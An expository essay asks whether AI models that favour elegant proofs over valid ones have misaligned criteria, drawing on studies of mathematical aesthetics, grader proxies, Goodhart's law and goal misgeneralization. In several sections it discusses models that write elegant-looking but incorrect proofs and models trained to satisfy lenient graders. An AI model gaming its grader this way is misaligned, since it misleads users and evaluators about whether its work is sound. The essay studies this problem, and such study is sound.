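# Do AI systems that prefer elegant outputs to merely valid ones have misaligned criteria?

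## What it means to prefer an elegant output to a valid one

Large language models are computer systems trained on huge amounts of text. They produce text of their own, including mathematical proofs, computer programs and explanations. An output is *valid* if it meets the stated requirement, so a valid proof has no gaps, a valid program does what the user asked for, and a valid explanation is true. People prefer some valid outputs to others for their economy, clarity, insight or surprise, and usually call these qualities *elegance*. A model could, in principle, favour elegance at the expense of validity. Whether and how it would then have gone wrong depends on what "favour" means, which a small example from school mathematics helps to clarify.

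### One theorem, three arguments

The first n odd numbers add up to n². ThatsMaths' *Proofs without Words* (2023) gives a one-line proof by induction. The claim holds for n = 1, because 1 = 1². If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the claim also holds for n + 1. It therefore holds for every positive integer n.

The same theorem has a famous picture. Three dots wrapped in an L shape around a single dot make a 2 × 2 square, and five more wrapped around that make a 3 × 3 square. An L-shaped border around an n × n square needs n dots along one side, n along the other and one for the corner, which makes 2n + 1, the next odd number. Sangwin and Tanswell (2023), in *Developing new picture proofs that the sums of the first n odd…*, credit the picture to Nicomachus of Gerasa, around 100 CE, and point out that it rests on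 the same fact as the induction, that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1.

A spot check shows the pattern in three sums: 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². This is the shortest of the three arguments, it reads well, and its conclusion is true, but it doesn't prove that conclusion because the same sums fit a false claim, that the total is n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3). This formula agrees with n² at 1, 2 and 3 but gives 22 at n = 4, where the odd numbers add up to 16.

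One might object that the picture also covers only a few cases, since nobody can draw infinitely many borders. ThatsMaths does not treat a proof without words as equivalent to a proof, because it lacks a systematic argument and an illustration can mislead. In *Visual thinking and simplicity in proof*, Cain (2018) discusses a related picture, for the sum 1 + 2 + … + n, and reports that mathematicians and philosophers split about evenly over whether it encodes an induction or merely suggests one. Cain also describes a way of reading it without induction: the viewer never notices which particular n the diagram shows, so the conclusion holds for every n. That independence from n seems the right test. The viewer can see why the border has 2n + 1 dots whatever its size, whereas the three sums offer no such reason. With the sentence about the border count attached, the picture is a valid proof.

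It is easy to cross that line by accident. While turning another picture of this theorem into algebra, Sangwin split the odd numbers into two groups, rewrote the groups as two runs of consecutive whole numbers, and lined up the runs in n columns that each add up to n. The argument is elegant, but a reader pointed out that it worked only for even n as written, an error that was trivial to repair.

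Language models have made the cruder version of the mistake, drawing a general conclusion from a few instances. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a study of models' answers to olympiad problems, calls this "Proof by Example". In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) built an automatic check for it and ran 29 models on 200 inequality problems. On average, 59.7% of a model's solutions failed the check, although OpenAI's o3 passed it 93.5% of the time. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the figures are out of date now that models prove research-level results, but the kind of error matters here more than its frequency.

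### Which preferences could be misaligned

Suppose a model could write either the induction or the picture, and it writes the picture. Both are valid, and it has chosen the one that is better by some standard. *The two-sided approximation and counting method* (2022) makes the same choice for this theorem, on the grounds that the induction does not explain why the total is a square.

Suppose instead that the model has the induction available but offers the spot check because it is neater. It has then given up validity for elegance. Or suppose that the process that selects the model's answer accepts the spot check as a proof because it looks like one. The model has then mistaken the look of elegance for validity rather than traded one for the other, since nothing in the process registered a loss.

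We need a standard to say which of these is a fault. A model has a *misaligned criterion* if, when ranking or shaping outputs, it systematically favours output A over output B, but the people whose judgement it is meant to serve would, on reflection, favour B over A.

By that definition, a preference for some valid proofs over others is usually harmless and often what evaluators want, but it can be misaligned if the model's taste differs from theirs. For instance, not everyone wants a visual proof. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians which of nine arguments best explained a fact about a cubic equation, and the visual argument came second from last. This result covers only one visual argument for one fact, and how far mathematicians agree about beauty is a separate question. Still, a model that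 drew pictures for those 38 people would have served them badly without writing anything false.

Giving up validity for elegance is the clearest candidate for misalignment. Someone who asks for a proof is asking for an argument that covers every n, and elegance doesn't make up for a gap. The size of the gap matters, though. Most readers would forgive Sangwin's missing case because any competent person can restore it, and Sangwin and Tanswell themselves remark that experts might just say "similarly when n is odd". The request matters too, since the picture alone is a valid answer for someone who wants only the intuition behind the theorem.

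Mistaking the appearance of soundness for soundness is harder to classify, because two different kinds of model can write the same bad proof. One ranks arguments by whether they are sound but misjudges this one, which is a failure of competence rather than of its criterion. The other ranks arguments by features that tend to accompany soundness, such as standard vocabulary and a tidy run of equations, and would keep doing so however capable it became. Only the second model has a misaligned criterion. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) found that models often write elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they fail to solve a problem. Either kind of model could produce this result, and so could a model that has no proof to offer but still has to write something.

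Without the words "on reflection", the definition would count a model that had learned to charm its evaluators as aligned, and people can be charmed. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, describe an earlier experiment by Sangwin and Kinnear in which undergraduates compared proofs of the odd-number theorem. The students gave similar answers whether they were asked how rigorous a proof was or how much insight it gave, though philosophers treat these as distinct qualities. In their own study, Kinnear and Inglis had students read Cantor's proof that the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be put in a list. Students who felt they understood the proof tended to rate it as more beautiful, but scores on two tests of understanding were almost unrelated to the ratings. Inglis (2026), in *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely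 understand it)*, suggests that a pleasing proof may make readers feel they understand it whether or not they do. The students knew in advance that Cantor's proof was correct, so the experiment did not test whether beauty hides errors, but it does give a reason not to treat an evaluator's first impression as their final judgment.

### How training could produce such a criterion

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of mostly human writing. It picks up habits of style, among other things. Later, during *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, a *grader* scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely.

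A person can be the grader, but people are slow and expensive, so developers often collect human comparisons and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which of two outputs people prefer. The reward model then scores outputs in their place. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score an output or pick the better of two, perhaps against a list of criteria. The check that Sheng and colleagues built is an LLM judge used only to flag conclusions that rest solely on specific instances.

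*Proof assistants*, by contrast, are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, a widely used one, would reject the spot check and accept the induction. It would also accept a clumsy induction ten times as long, because it checks only for validity. The method now extends to advanced mathematics. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic's model Claude put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, largely autonomously, in eleven days.

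People may value some things that no written check can capture. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered records of real choices, such as which answers readers of a mathematics forum voted up. They tried to predict the choices first with programs, then with programs plus written criteria applied by a language model, and finally with a model trained directly on the texts and choices. In mathematics, the directly trained model kept a lead of 8% to 26%, depending on the task. They call this lead a gap and do not claim that all of it is unspoken knowledge.

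A grader with no direct measure of elegance has to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *What makes a theorem interesting?* reports that most current systems for judging how interesting a theorem is use just one proxy, such as how long the proof is compared with the statement. These proxies are subject to *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. According to the usual version of the law, a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it.

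The odd-number theorem shows how this happens. If a grader rewards shortness and the model starts from a wordy induction, cutting the repetition raises the score and improves the proof. Cutting the explanatory remarks raises the score again, but makes the proof somewhat harder for a beginner, though not for an expert. After that, the model can only shorten the proof by cutting into the argument itself, and training ends at the spot check or the bare formula. Shortness is a decent guide for the proofs that people ordinarily write, but rewarding it pushes the outputs outside that range. A *correctness filter*, which compares outputs for elegance only after discarding invalid ones, removes the reward for cutting into the argument but still rewards cutting the remarks that help a beginner.

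Spangher and colleagues found a related effect in models of preference. The more emphasis was put on stated criteria, the more the models lost the unstated part of the preference, but emphasising the unstated part did not make them lose the stated criteria.

In all of these cases the fault lies with the grader, and real graders have such faults. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes small models that award the point for Hall's theorem, a standard result in combinatorics, when the words "Hall's theorem" appear in the student's text. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its automatic grader tends to give too much credit to polished frameworks and technical vocabulary without checking that the key conditions hold. That grader was not lenient overall, since it marked proofs too low by more than a point about as often as too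 high (12.2% against 10.8%). A model trained against graders like these could learn to produce what they reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term *goal misspecification* for training objectives that fail to capture what people intended.

Even a sound grader does not guarantee that a model will aim at validity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that competently pursue an undesired goal even though the specification was correct. In a standard example, an agent in a video game is rewarded for collecting a coin and for nothing else. During training the coin sits at the end of the level, and the agent learns to go there whether or not the coin is present. Something similar could happen to a model trained to write proofs with Lean as its grader, if the problems were so easy that its neat attempts were nearly always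 valid. Aiming at neatness would then earn the same reward as aiming at validity, and training would not favor either. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the problem to this kind of tie, in which several objectives fit the training situations equally well and lead to different behavior only in new ones.

The proof case is hypothetical, and Lean's rejections would separate elegance from validity once the model began to produce more than a few neat but invalid proofs. Still, a bad grader needs replacing, while a model that learned the wrong lesson from a good grader needs harder and more varied problems rather than a better grader.

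### What counts as seeing a preference

A model's "preference" here means a regularity in what it writes and picks, whatever the cause. The easiest regularity to observe is how a model writes when nobody asks for a particular style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had three models write new proofs of all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in five separate runs, citing only what Euclid's system makes available. The citations in one AI run resembled those in another nearly twice as closely as they resembled the citations in the human proofs. This suggests that the models have a stable default style that differs from the human one, but it doesn't explain much about why. They may write that way because their training text made it easiest.

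Choices between given outputs show more about how a judge ranks them. Mejía Ramos and colleagues showed each of 38 mathematicians twenty pairs of proofs and asked which proof in each pair was the better explanation. A standard statistical model then used these choices to give every proof a number, such that a proof with number a beats a proof with number b with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). Two of the nine proofs made the same argument in different amounts of detail. The less detailed one got 1.52 and the more detailed one −0.18, which implies that the less detailed version would win about 85% of the time. A researcher can give a language model pairs in the same way, such as the induction and the spot check. The result shows how the model ranks proofs as a judge, which may not match how it writes them.

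If a researcher asks a model for shorter or simpler proofs and a smaller share of them are correct, the model has given up some validity for style. Petrov and colleagues found that prompts could shift each of their measures of an individual proof's style, often with a moderate drop in correctness, though each model kept most of its default style. Such a drop doesn't necessarily show that the model values style over validity, because the request also makes the task harder. A mathematician told to prove everything with pictures would also get fewer theorems right, without changing their view of what counts as a proof.

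## What people mean by elegance and how far they agree

A model that ranks proofs differently from its evaluators may have a misaligned criterion, but only if the evaluators' own ranking is fairly stable. Mathematicians often talk as if they had such a ranking. They call one another's proofs beautiful or deep, and give prizes for work they describe that way. They are less clear about what these words mean. The mathematician Terence Tao listed twenty-one features that can make mathematics good, including elegance, creativity and depth, and presented the list as incomplete.

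### Is an elegant proof a simple one?

The traditional view is that elegance is simplicity. The mathematician Michael Atiyah called the two "more or less synonymous". If that is right, rewarding a model for simple proofs is a reasonable way to reward elegant ones.

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, tested the idea on 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students. Each participant thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it, on a five-point scale. Inglis and Aberdein then used factor analysis to find groups of words whose ratings rose and fell together. If people who call their proof "striking" also tend to call it "ingenious", the two words probably express one underlying judgment.

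The analysis produced five factors that together accounted for 44.7% of the variation. Inglis and Aberdein set one aside because it consisted mostly of words like "careless" and "flimsy" that hardly any participants applied to their proofs. They named the other four aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. These are close to independent, so we can infer little about whether someone finds a proof beautiful from whether they find it precise. "Beautiful" and "elegant" fall under aesthetics, alongside "ingenious" and "deep". "Simple" falls under intricacy, at the opposite end from "dense" and "difficult".

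The correlations between single words support the same conclusion. "Beautiful" and "elegant" had a correlation of 0.75, the highest of any pair in the study, so treating them as one quality seems safe. The correlation between "elegant" and "simple" was only 0.15, and the correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Inglis and Aberdein suggest that so many mathematicians have equated beauty with simplicity because simple proofs are easier to remember, and so come to mind first when someone asks for a beautiful one. They also doubt that people know the reasons for their own judgments. In an experiment they cite, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice, but before the explanation the experimenters sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed about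 three-quarters of these swaps and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. A mathematician's theory of elegance could also be made up after the fact, which is a reason for caution about any list of criteria that experts write for a grader.

However, the result is about the word "simple", which some people use as a mild insult, and we can't infer from it whether readers would like a shorter version of a given proof more. Each participant also rated a different proof, so we can learn from the study how mathematicians use these words, but not whether two of them would apply the same words to the same proof.

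### Shared rankings, different ratings

In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein gave a group of mathematicians a single, very short proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, which states that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. Among all lines through at least two of the points, and all the points off each line, choose the point P and line ℓ that are closest together. Suppose ℓ contained three of the points. Then two of them would lie on the same side of the spot on ℓ nearest to P (one might be exactly at that spot). The nearer of these two would be closer to the line joining P to the farther one than P is to ℓ, which is impossible because P and ℓ are the closest pair. So ℓ contains exactly two points.

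Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler call this proof "simply the best" in *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection inspired by the mathematician Paul Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of perfect proofs. But *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) reports that 60.4% of the 112 mathematicians who took part put the proof below the midpoint of the aesthetic scale and 31.5% put it above.

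Mathematicians rarely disagree in public, which is odd if their private opinions differ this much. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, suspected that mathematicians influence one another. They recruited 203 research mathematicians and analysed the answers of 194. All of them read the Sylvester–Gallai proof and rated it on an aesthetic scale from 4 to 20, but a random half also saw a note that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Pure mathematicians who saw the note gave the proof an average of 12.69, compared with 10.55 among those who did not, a difference of 2.15 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 3.58). The note made no detectable difference among applied mathematicians and statisticians (10.43 with the note, 10.81 without).

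Inglis and Aberdein think the note worked only on pure mathematicians because they are the ones who know about Erdős's book. The note did not detectably change ratings of intricacy, precision or utility, so it probably did not just raise people's general opinion of the proof. This may not be conformity in a bad sense, since a reader who trusts the source may look harder for what is clever in the proof and find it.

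The aesthetic score in this experiment is also a problem, because it adds up ratings for "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking" but leaves out "beautiful" and "elegant". Someone could consider the proof very elegant and still hesitate to call it profound. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence against its elegance than they seem, although opinions still varied widely.

Sa and colleagues suspected that the rating scale itself creates some of the disagreement. Two mathematicians might rank ten proofs in the same order, but one might call half of them beautiful and the other only the best. So Sa and colleagues asked 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates to compare equations instead of rating them. Each participant saw 20 pairs drawn from a set of 20 equations and picked the more beautiful equation in each pair. Sa and colleagues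 then used these choices to compute a score for every equation, with the same statistical model that Mejía Ramos and colleagues used for explanations.

To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split each population into groups of twelve, scored the equations separately for each group and compared the results. The average correlation between groups was about 0.72 for both sets of mathematicians and 0.70 for the undergraduates. The British and Chinese mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.85, and those of the British mathematicians and the undergraduates at 0.78. All three populations ranked Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, first.

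In a second study, 31 British mathematicians judged eight proofs, and their agreement was only slightly lower, at 0.64. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes came first with a score of 1.13, and an algebraic proof of an inequality came last with −0.83. Those scores imply that a mathematician would prefer Euclid's proof to the algebraic one about 88% of the time. The second and third proofs scored 0.44 and 0.30, which implies a preference of only about 53%. Mathematicians seem to agree on which proofs are very good and which are dull, but not on the precise order of those in between.

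These figures compare averages over a dozen people, which hide a lot of personal variation, so they don't show how far individuals agree. Familiarity may also explain some of the consensus, since Euler's identity is famous for its beauty and Sa and colleagues did not measure how well participants knew each equation. Still, the comparisons reveal an order that the ratings obscured. This is encouraging for developers because reward models also learn from comparisons.

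Shortness was a better predictor here than simplicity was in the adjective study. For British mathematicians, ten extra characters in an equation predicted a drop of 0.89 in its score, almost a quarter of the gap between the best and the worst. The effect was also significant for the undergraduates. For the Chinese mathematicians it was in the same direction but not significant. Sa and colleagues call their character count a crude measure of simplicity, and applied it only to equations. Because an equation has no reasoning to leave out, the result gives little support for rewarding short proofs.

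In a doctoral thesis, Sa concludes that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which mathematical objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what makes them so. In *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, Johnson and Steinerberger (2019) found that laypeople judged the beauty of simple mathematical arguments mainly by their elegance, profundity and clarity, and used the same three qualities to judge works of art.

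### Does elegance lead to truth?

Even a widely shared taste could be a bad guide to what is correct. Henri Poincaré described mathematical beauty as a real feeling that all true mathematicians recognise, and G. H. Hardy wrote that "there is no permanent place in the world for ugly mathematics". Neither man quite claimed that beautiful mathematics is more likely to be right. The physicist Paul Dirac went further, arguing that beauty in equations matters more than agreement with experiment. Hermann Weyl, who worked in both mathematics and physics, said that when he had to choose between the true and the beautiful, he usually chose the beautiful.

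Nobody has to choose between elegance and validity in a finished proof because, as Inglis and Aberdein point out, an invalid proof isn't a proof at all and so can't be a beautiful one. The dispute matters earlier, when a mathematician is deciding which conjecture to believe or which unfinished argument to pursue. It also matters for any grader that has to judge an argument it can't fully check.

There are ordinary reasons to expect some connection between elegance and correctness. A short proof has fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed. A reader can also hold all its steps in mind at once, an advantage that Johnson and Steinerberger trace to Descartes and Hume. They also describe experiments in which people treat the simplicity of an explanation as a sign that it is likely to be true. But people also recognise that an explanation can be too simple to account for the facts, and they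 prefer a moderately complex one when the facts are complicated.

The philosopher Cain Todd doubts that beauty and truth are generally connected, because it is hard to see why a theory's aesthetic qualities should track whether it fits the evidence. In *Mathematical Beauty and the Evolution of the Standards of Mathematical Proof*, McAllister proposes a mechanism, the *aesthetic induction*, by which scientists come to find a property beautiful roughly in proportion to the past success of theories that had it. On this account, beauty is related to truth because a sense of beauty reflects what has worked so far.

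It follows that beauty should mislead people when the problems change, as it did in McAllister's main example. From Newton's time to the end of the nineteenth century, successful physical theories increasingly let physicists picture what was going on, and physicists came to demand such pictures. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg published a theory of subatomic particles, matrix mechanics, that offered none. It worked, but many physicists found it repulsive. They soon found Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics far more attractive, partly because it seemed to let them picture a particle as a packet of waves. The two theories turned out to make the same predictions, and further experiments showed that the pictures were wrong. By the 1960s physicists had dropped the demand for pictures, and some regretted its influence because they thought it had held physics back.

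One episode from physics can't establish a law about mathematics, and McAllister presents the extension to proofs as a conjecture. Todd would also object that a judgment that tracks past success isn't an aesthetic judgment, but that objection is about what to call the judgment and doesn't affect the practical point. If McAllister is right, a taste for elegance is most useful on problems similar to those that formed it and least useful on unfamiliar ones, where people and models may be most likely to rely on it.

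### What checks and written criteria leave out

Developers usually can't ask a panel of mathematicians to compare every output, so they write checks and criteria instead. In October 2026, Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's taste these capture. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, along with 317 million real judgments of them, and set up 42 prediction tasks. The mathematics tasks include predicting which answers on a question-and-answer site the asker accepted or other readers voted up, and which contributions maintainers accepted into a large library of formal proofs. The software tasks are similar, with changes to programs in place of proofs.

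The three predictors are again programs alone, programs plus written criteria, and a "full" model trained directly on people's choices. The full model usually took the criteria scores as input too.

They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a task about which short stories readers voted up, programs and criteria together scored 0.665 and the full predictor scored 0.792. Programs and criteria therefore achieved 0.165 of the full predictor's 0.292 improvement over guessing, or about 57%, leaving a gap of 43%. The 8% to 26% given earlier for mathematics is the same kind of gap, and the range for software was 8% to 28%. In both fields, then, programs and written criteria together can account for roughly three-quarters or more of what the full predictor can learn.

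A gap like this could be an illusion if Spangher and colleagues had missed some good criteria. They used four automated methods to propose criteria in successive rounds, then estimated how much further searching could improve the score, much as ecologists estimate the number of unseen species from how often new ones still turn up. If the last round improved the score by G and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, they estimate that further searching would add at most G × μ / (1 − μ). For example, if G is 0.006 and μ is 0.25, at most 0.002 would remain. This assumes that the most valuable criteria tend to turn up early. They tested the estimate by cutting their searches short at 30 different points, and the next rounds never added more than the estimated maximum.

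The full predictor could also have scored well by using irrelevant clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a text. Spangher and colleagues searched for such clues and removed them or corrected for them. On the story task, these corrections lowered the full predictor's score towards 0.73, still above the 0.668 they estimated as the ceiling for stated criteria. They also tried better instructions, stronger judges and other ways of combining the criteria, but none of these closed the gap.

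Automated checks of correctness barely helped to predict which answer to a mathematics question the asker would accept, scoring 0.55 at most, while written criteria reached about 0.65. The most useful criteria were whether every inference was warranted and whether the argument was "brief, inevitable, clear". Perhaps most of the competing answers were correct, so correctness could not separate them, or perhaps the checks were poor, since a language model wrote them and nobody built a proper checker by hand. For software changes, the best checks were whether the code still passed its tests. The best written criteria were whether the author explained the change and kept it to a single purpose, which have more to do with courtesy than with elegance.

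Two people then compared texts that scored high on the full predictor but low on the stated criteria with texts where the gap between the two scores was small. They most often mentioned clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty, which are easy to name but hard to turn into a rule. Gaps also tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision. Votes by a whole community were harder to capture in words than the selections of editors or prize juries.

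The finding that stressing stated criteria loses the unstated part of a preference rests on limited evidence. Spangher and colleagues generated 18 responses to each prompt with three language models and ranked them with both the criteria-based predictor and the full one. On average, the full predictor's top-ranked response was around the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, whereas the criteria-based predictor's was only around the 60th percentile of the full ranking. They did not ask people which responses they preferred or train a model on either ranking. Some of the asymmetry also comes from the design of the comparison, because the full predictor has access to the criteria scores while the criteria-based one lacks what the full predictor has learned. The result is consistent with Goodhart's law but does not yet demonstrate it.

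People's actual choices provide better evidence. When the two predictors picked different answers to a mathematics question, the asker had accepted the full predictor's pick about 1.4 times as often as the other's. So a grader that relies on written criteria does somewhat worse in mathematics.

Spangher and colleagues have good reason not to equate the gap with unspoken, or tacit, knowledge. They ruled out a number of other explanations, but this doesn't show what does explain the gap. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an expert might have been able to state more. The decisions are also imperfect evidence of taste, since a maintainer may accept a change because it was urgent. For most tasks, the data can't distinguish a shared but unstated preference from differences between individual judges.

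### What mathematicians ask of AI proofs

When mathematicians discuss what AI should do for their subject, they talk more about understanding than about beauty. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, calls for action on the challenges that AI poses to mathematical research. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) explains why he helped write the declaration and describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, took a similar position in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding and that AI companies do harm by treating famous problems as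 benchmarks.

Mathematicians reacted to computer proofs in much this way long before language models. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to about 2,000 particular maps and had a computer check them all. According to McAllister, nearly all mathematicians agreed that this settled the question, but many kept looking for an argument that would show why four colours are enough.

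Rewarding beauty would be an unreliable way to get such arguments. In the ratings that Inglis and Aberdein collected, "beautiful" correlated at 0.57 with "enlightening" but only 0.20 with "explanatory". A model could learn to write proofs that mathematicians admire but that lack the explanation they wanted.

Mathematicians' tastes may also change. McAllister predicts that as computer-assisted proofs keep succeeding, mathematicians will come to see them as a source of understanding and perhaps of beauty, as physicists did with quantum theory. If so, a model that exactly matches its evaluators' taste today could fail to match it later, and they would not necessarily reject on reflection a style of proof they dislike now.

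## What a model learns about elegance from human text

Before any grader scores a model's proofs, the model has trained on many proofs written by people with their own tastes. Pretraining raises the probability that the model gives to whatever word the author wrote next, whether that word serves the argument or the style. If most authors begin an induction with "The claim holds for n = 1", the model learns the phrase the same way it learns the algebra that follows.

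### Finished work

Mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) describes a proof as the product of trying many approaches and checking the work, although the final text shows only the result. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) makes the same point about human writing on the web, which it treats as a compressed version of the thinking behind it. A student who sees the L-shaped borders in a textbook doesn't see the arrangements of dots that didn't work. Library code goes through a similar filter. In Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for Lean, maintainers review even the documentation at the top of each file.

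A model trained on such work learns the polished form along with the content. It sees few examples of one without the other, because a finished proof is usually both tidy and valid. A model that writes what looks like a finished proof would therefore predict most published proofs about as well as one that writes a sound argument in finished form. This ambiguity is like the one between the coin and the end of the level.

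Elegance and validity aren't perfectly linked in human text. A model needs some algebra to predict that (n + 1)² follows n² + 2n + 1, so pretraining pushes it towards competence. The web also contains botched homework and forum threads in which somebody points out a gap in an argument. But these texts mostly teach the model which style belongs where, and don't require it to prefer one style.

Both papers try to restore the missing thinking. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* used a language model to write plausible thoughts for 150,000 scientific and technical texts and 150,000 legal ones, then used the texts and thoughts together as training data. However, these thoughts are the model's guesses and may be tidier than the original authors' actual thinking.

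### Simple functions and simple outputs

A taste for simplicity might also come from the network rather than the text. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions among the many that fit their training data, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. This bias does not imply that they also prefer simple proofs.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured the bias in small networks that take seven bits and return one. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists. A function counts as simple if a standard compression method can shorten its list a lot. "Return the first bit" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses well, while a list of coin tosses hardly compresses. Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded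 which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity K rose, with an upper limit of about 2^(−aK + b) for constants a and b.

They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test half. The networks did far better than chance when the true function was simple. Starting some networks from more widely scattered parameters weakened the bias. These networks fitted the training half just as well but made more mistakes on the test half. All the networks did badly when the true function was very complex. These results are good evidence that the bias itself helps networks generalise. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related theoretical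 conclusion, that keeping a network's weights small is enough to strongly favour functions that a short program can compute.

The bias is toward simple rules connecting inputs to outputs, not toward simple outputs. Every output in the experiment was a single bit, so no output could be neater than another. A simple rule can also have terrible outputs, as "repeat the question a thousand times" does. In mathematics, the bias might even work against elegance. A model that answered every request about sums of whole numbers with the same wordy induction would be following a simpler rule than one that found the right visual proof for each sum.

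The bias could still matter when two criteria fit the training texts equally well. "Looks like a finished proof" may be a simpler rule than "has no gap", and if so, a network trained on texts that fit both would be more likely to learn the first. This is a conjecture, and seven-bit functions are very different from proofs.

### Do models pick what mathematicians pick?

If models absorb people's taste from their writing, their judgments should resemble people's. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, tested this with judgments of how interesting mathematics problems are, a quality related to elegance but distinct from it. They recruited 63 people with a college mathematics background through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each person rated the interest and difficulty of ten problems, mostly from American school competitions, from 0 to 100.

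They also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each competitor judged four olympiad problems and ticked reasons for finding them interesting from a list of eleven. The three most common reasons were that the problem statement is simple and elegant, that the solution needs no sophisticated techniques, and that the solution is elegant. The first reason combines "simple" with "elegant", but Inglis and Aberdein found that mathematicians hardly connect these words when they describe proofs, so it isn't clear which of them the competitors had in mind.

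Twelve language models rated the Prolific problems. Each model's average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the people were split in half, one half's average ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people did. But there were only 18 problems, and one of them was "What is 28 + 13?", which may have made agreement easier.

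The models did worse on every measure except the average rating. A model's ratings of a problem would have to move by 12 to 22 points on average to match the spread of people's ratings, compared with 9.5 points between two halves of the people. Models that reason at length before answering also tended to rate difficult problems as more interesting, and their two ratings were much more closely correlated (R² of 0.9 or more) than the average participant's (0.47). These models may be using difficulty as a proxy for interest.

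Mishra and colleagues also asked how important each of the eleven reasons is in general. The competitors' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important" on every reason, but most models, asked 50 times each, gave the same one or two answers. The comparison is a little unfair, since 50 answers from one model are not the same as answers from 50 people. More worryingly, the models' agreement with people didn't carry over to problems that models had written. On those, even the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's, which was not statistically significant.

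Ratings are also somewhat artificial, because people give them when a researcher asks. *What makes a theorem interesting?* uses choices that mathematicians had already made for their own purposes. It covers 237,115 theorems in Mathlib and counts a theorem as selected if a file's documentation lists it among the main results, if it appears on a curated list such as "100 theorems", or if its documentation refers to it by name. A weighted combination of measurable features ranked a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same subfield 78% of the time for main results and 83% for the other two groups. Selected theorems tend to have proofs that are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several subfields. Including how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the ranking.

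A grader that learned from these choices would have no reason to reward short proofs. Mathematicians can value a theorem for its depth and still want the shortest proof they can find, so interest and elegance need separate measures. Length on its own is also a poor measure of interest. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines, while a routine calculation can take pages.

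The LLM judge in the study, a Qwen model from 2024, rated each theorem's significance from 0 to 9. When it saw only the statement, it ranked the selected theorem higher 76% to 81% of the time. When it also saw the proof, it did about as well as the features did for main results and named theorems, and better for curated lists (82% against 78%). *What makes a theorem interesting?* attributes this lead to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. Part of the judge's apparent taste is therefore knowledge of reputation. Reputation also swayed the pure mathematicians who learned that a proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*.

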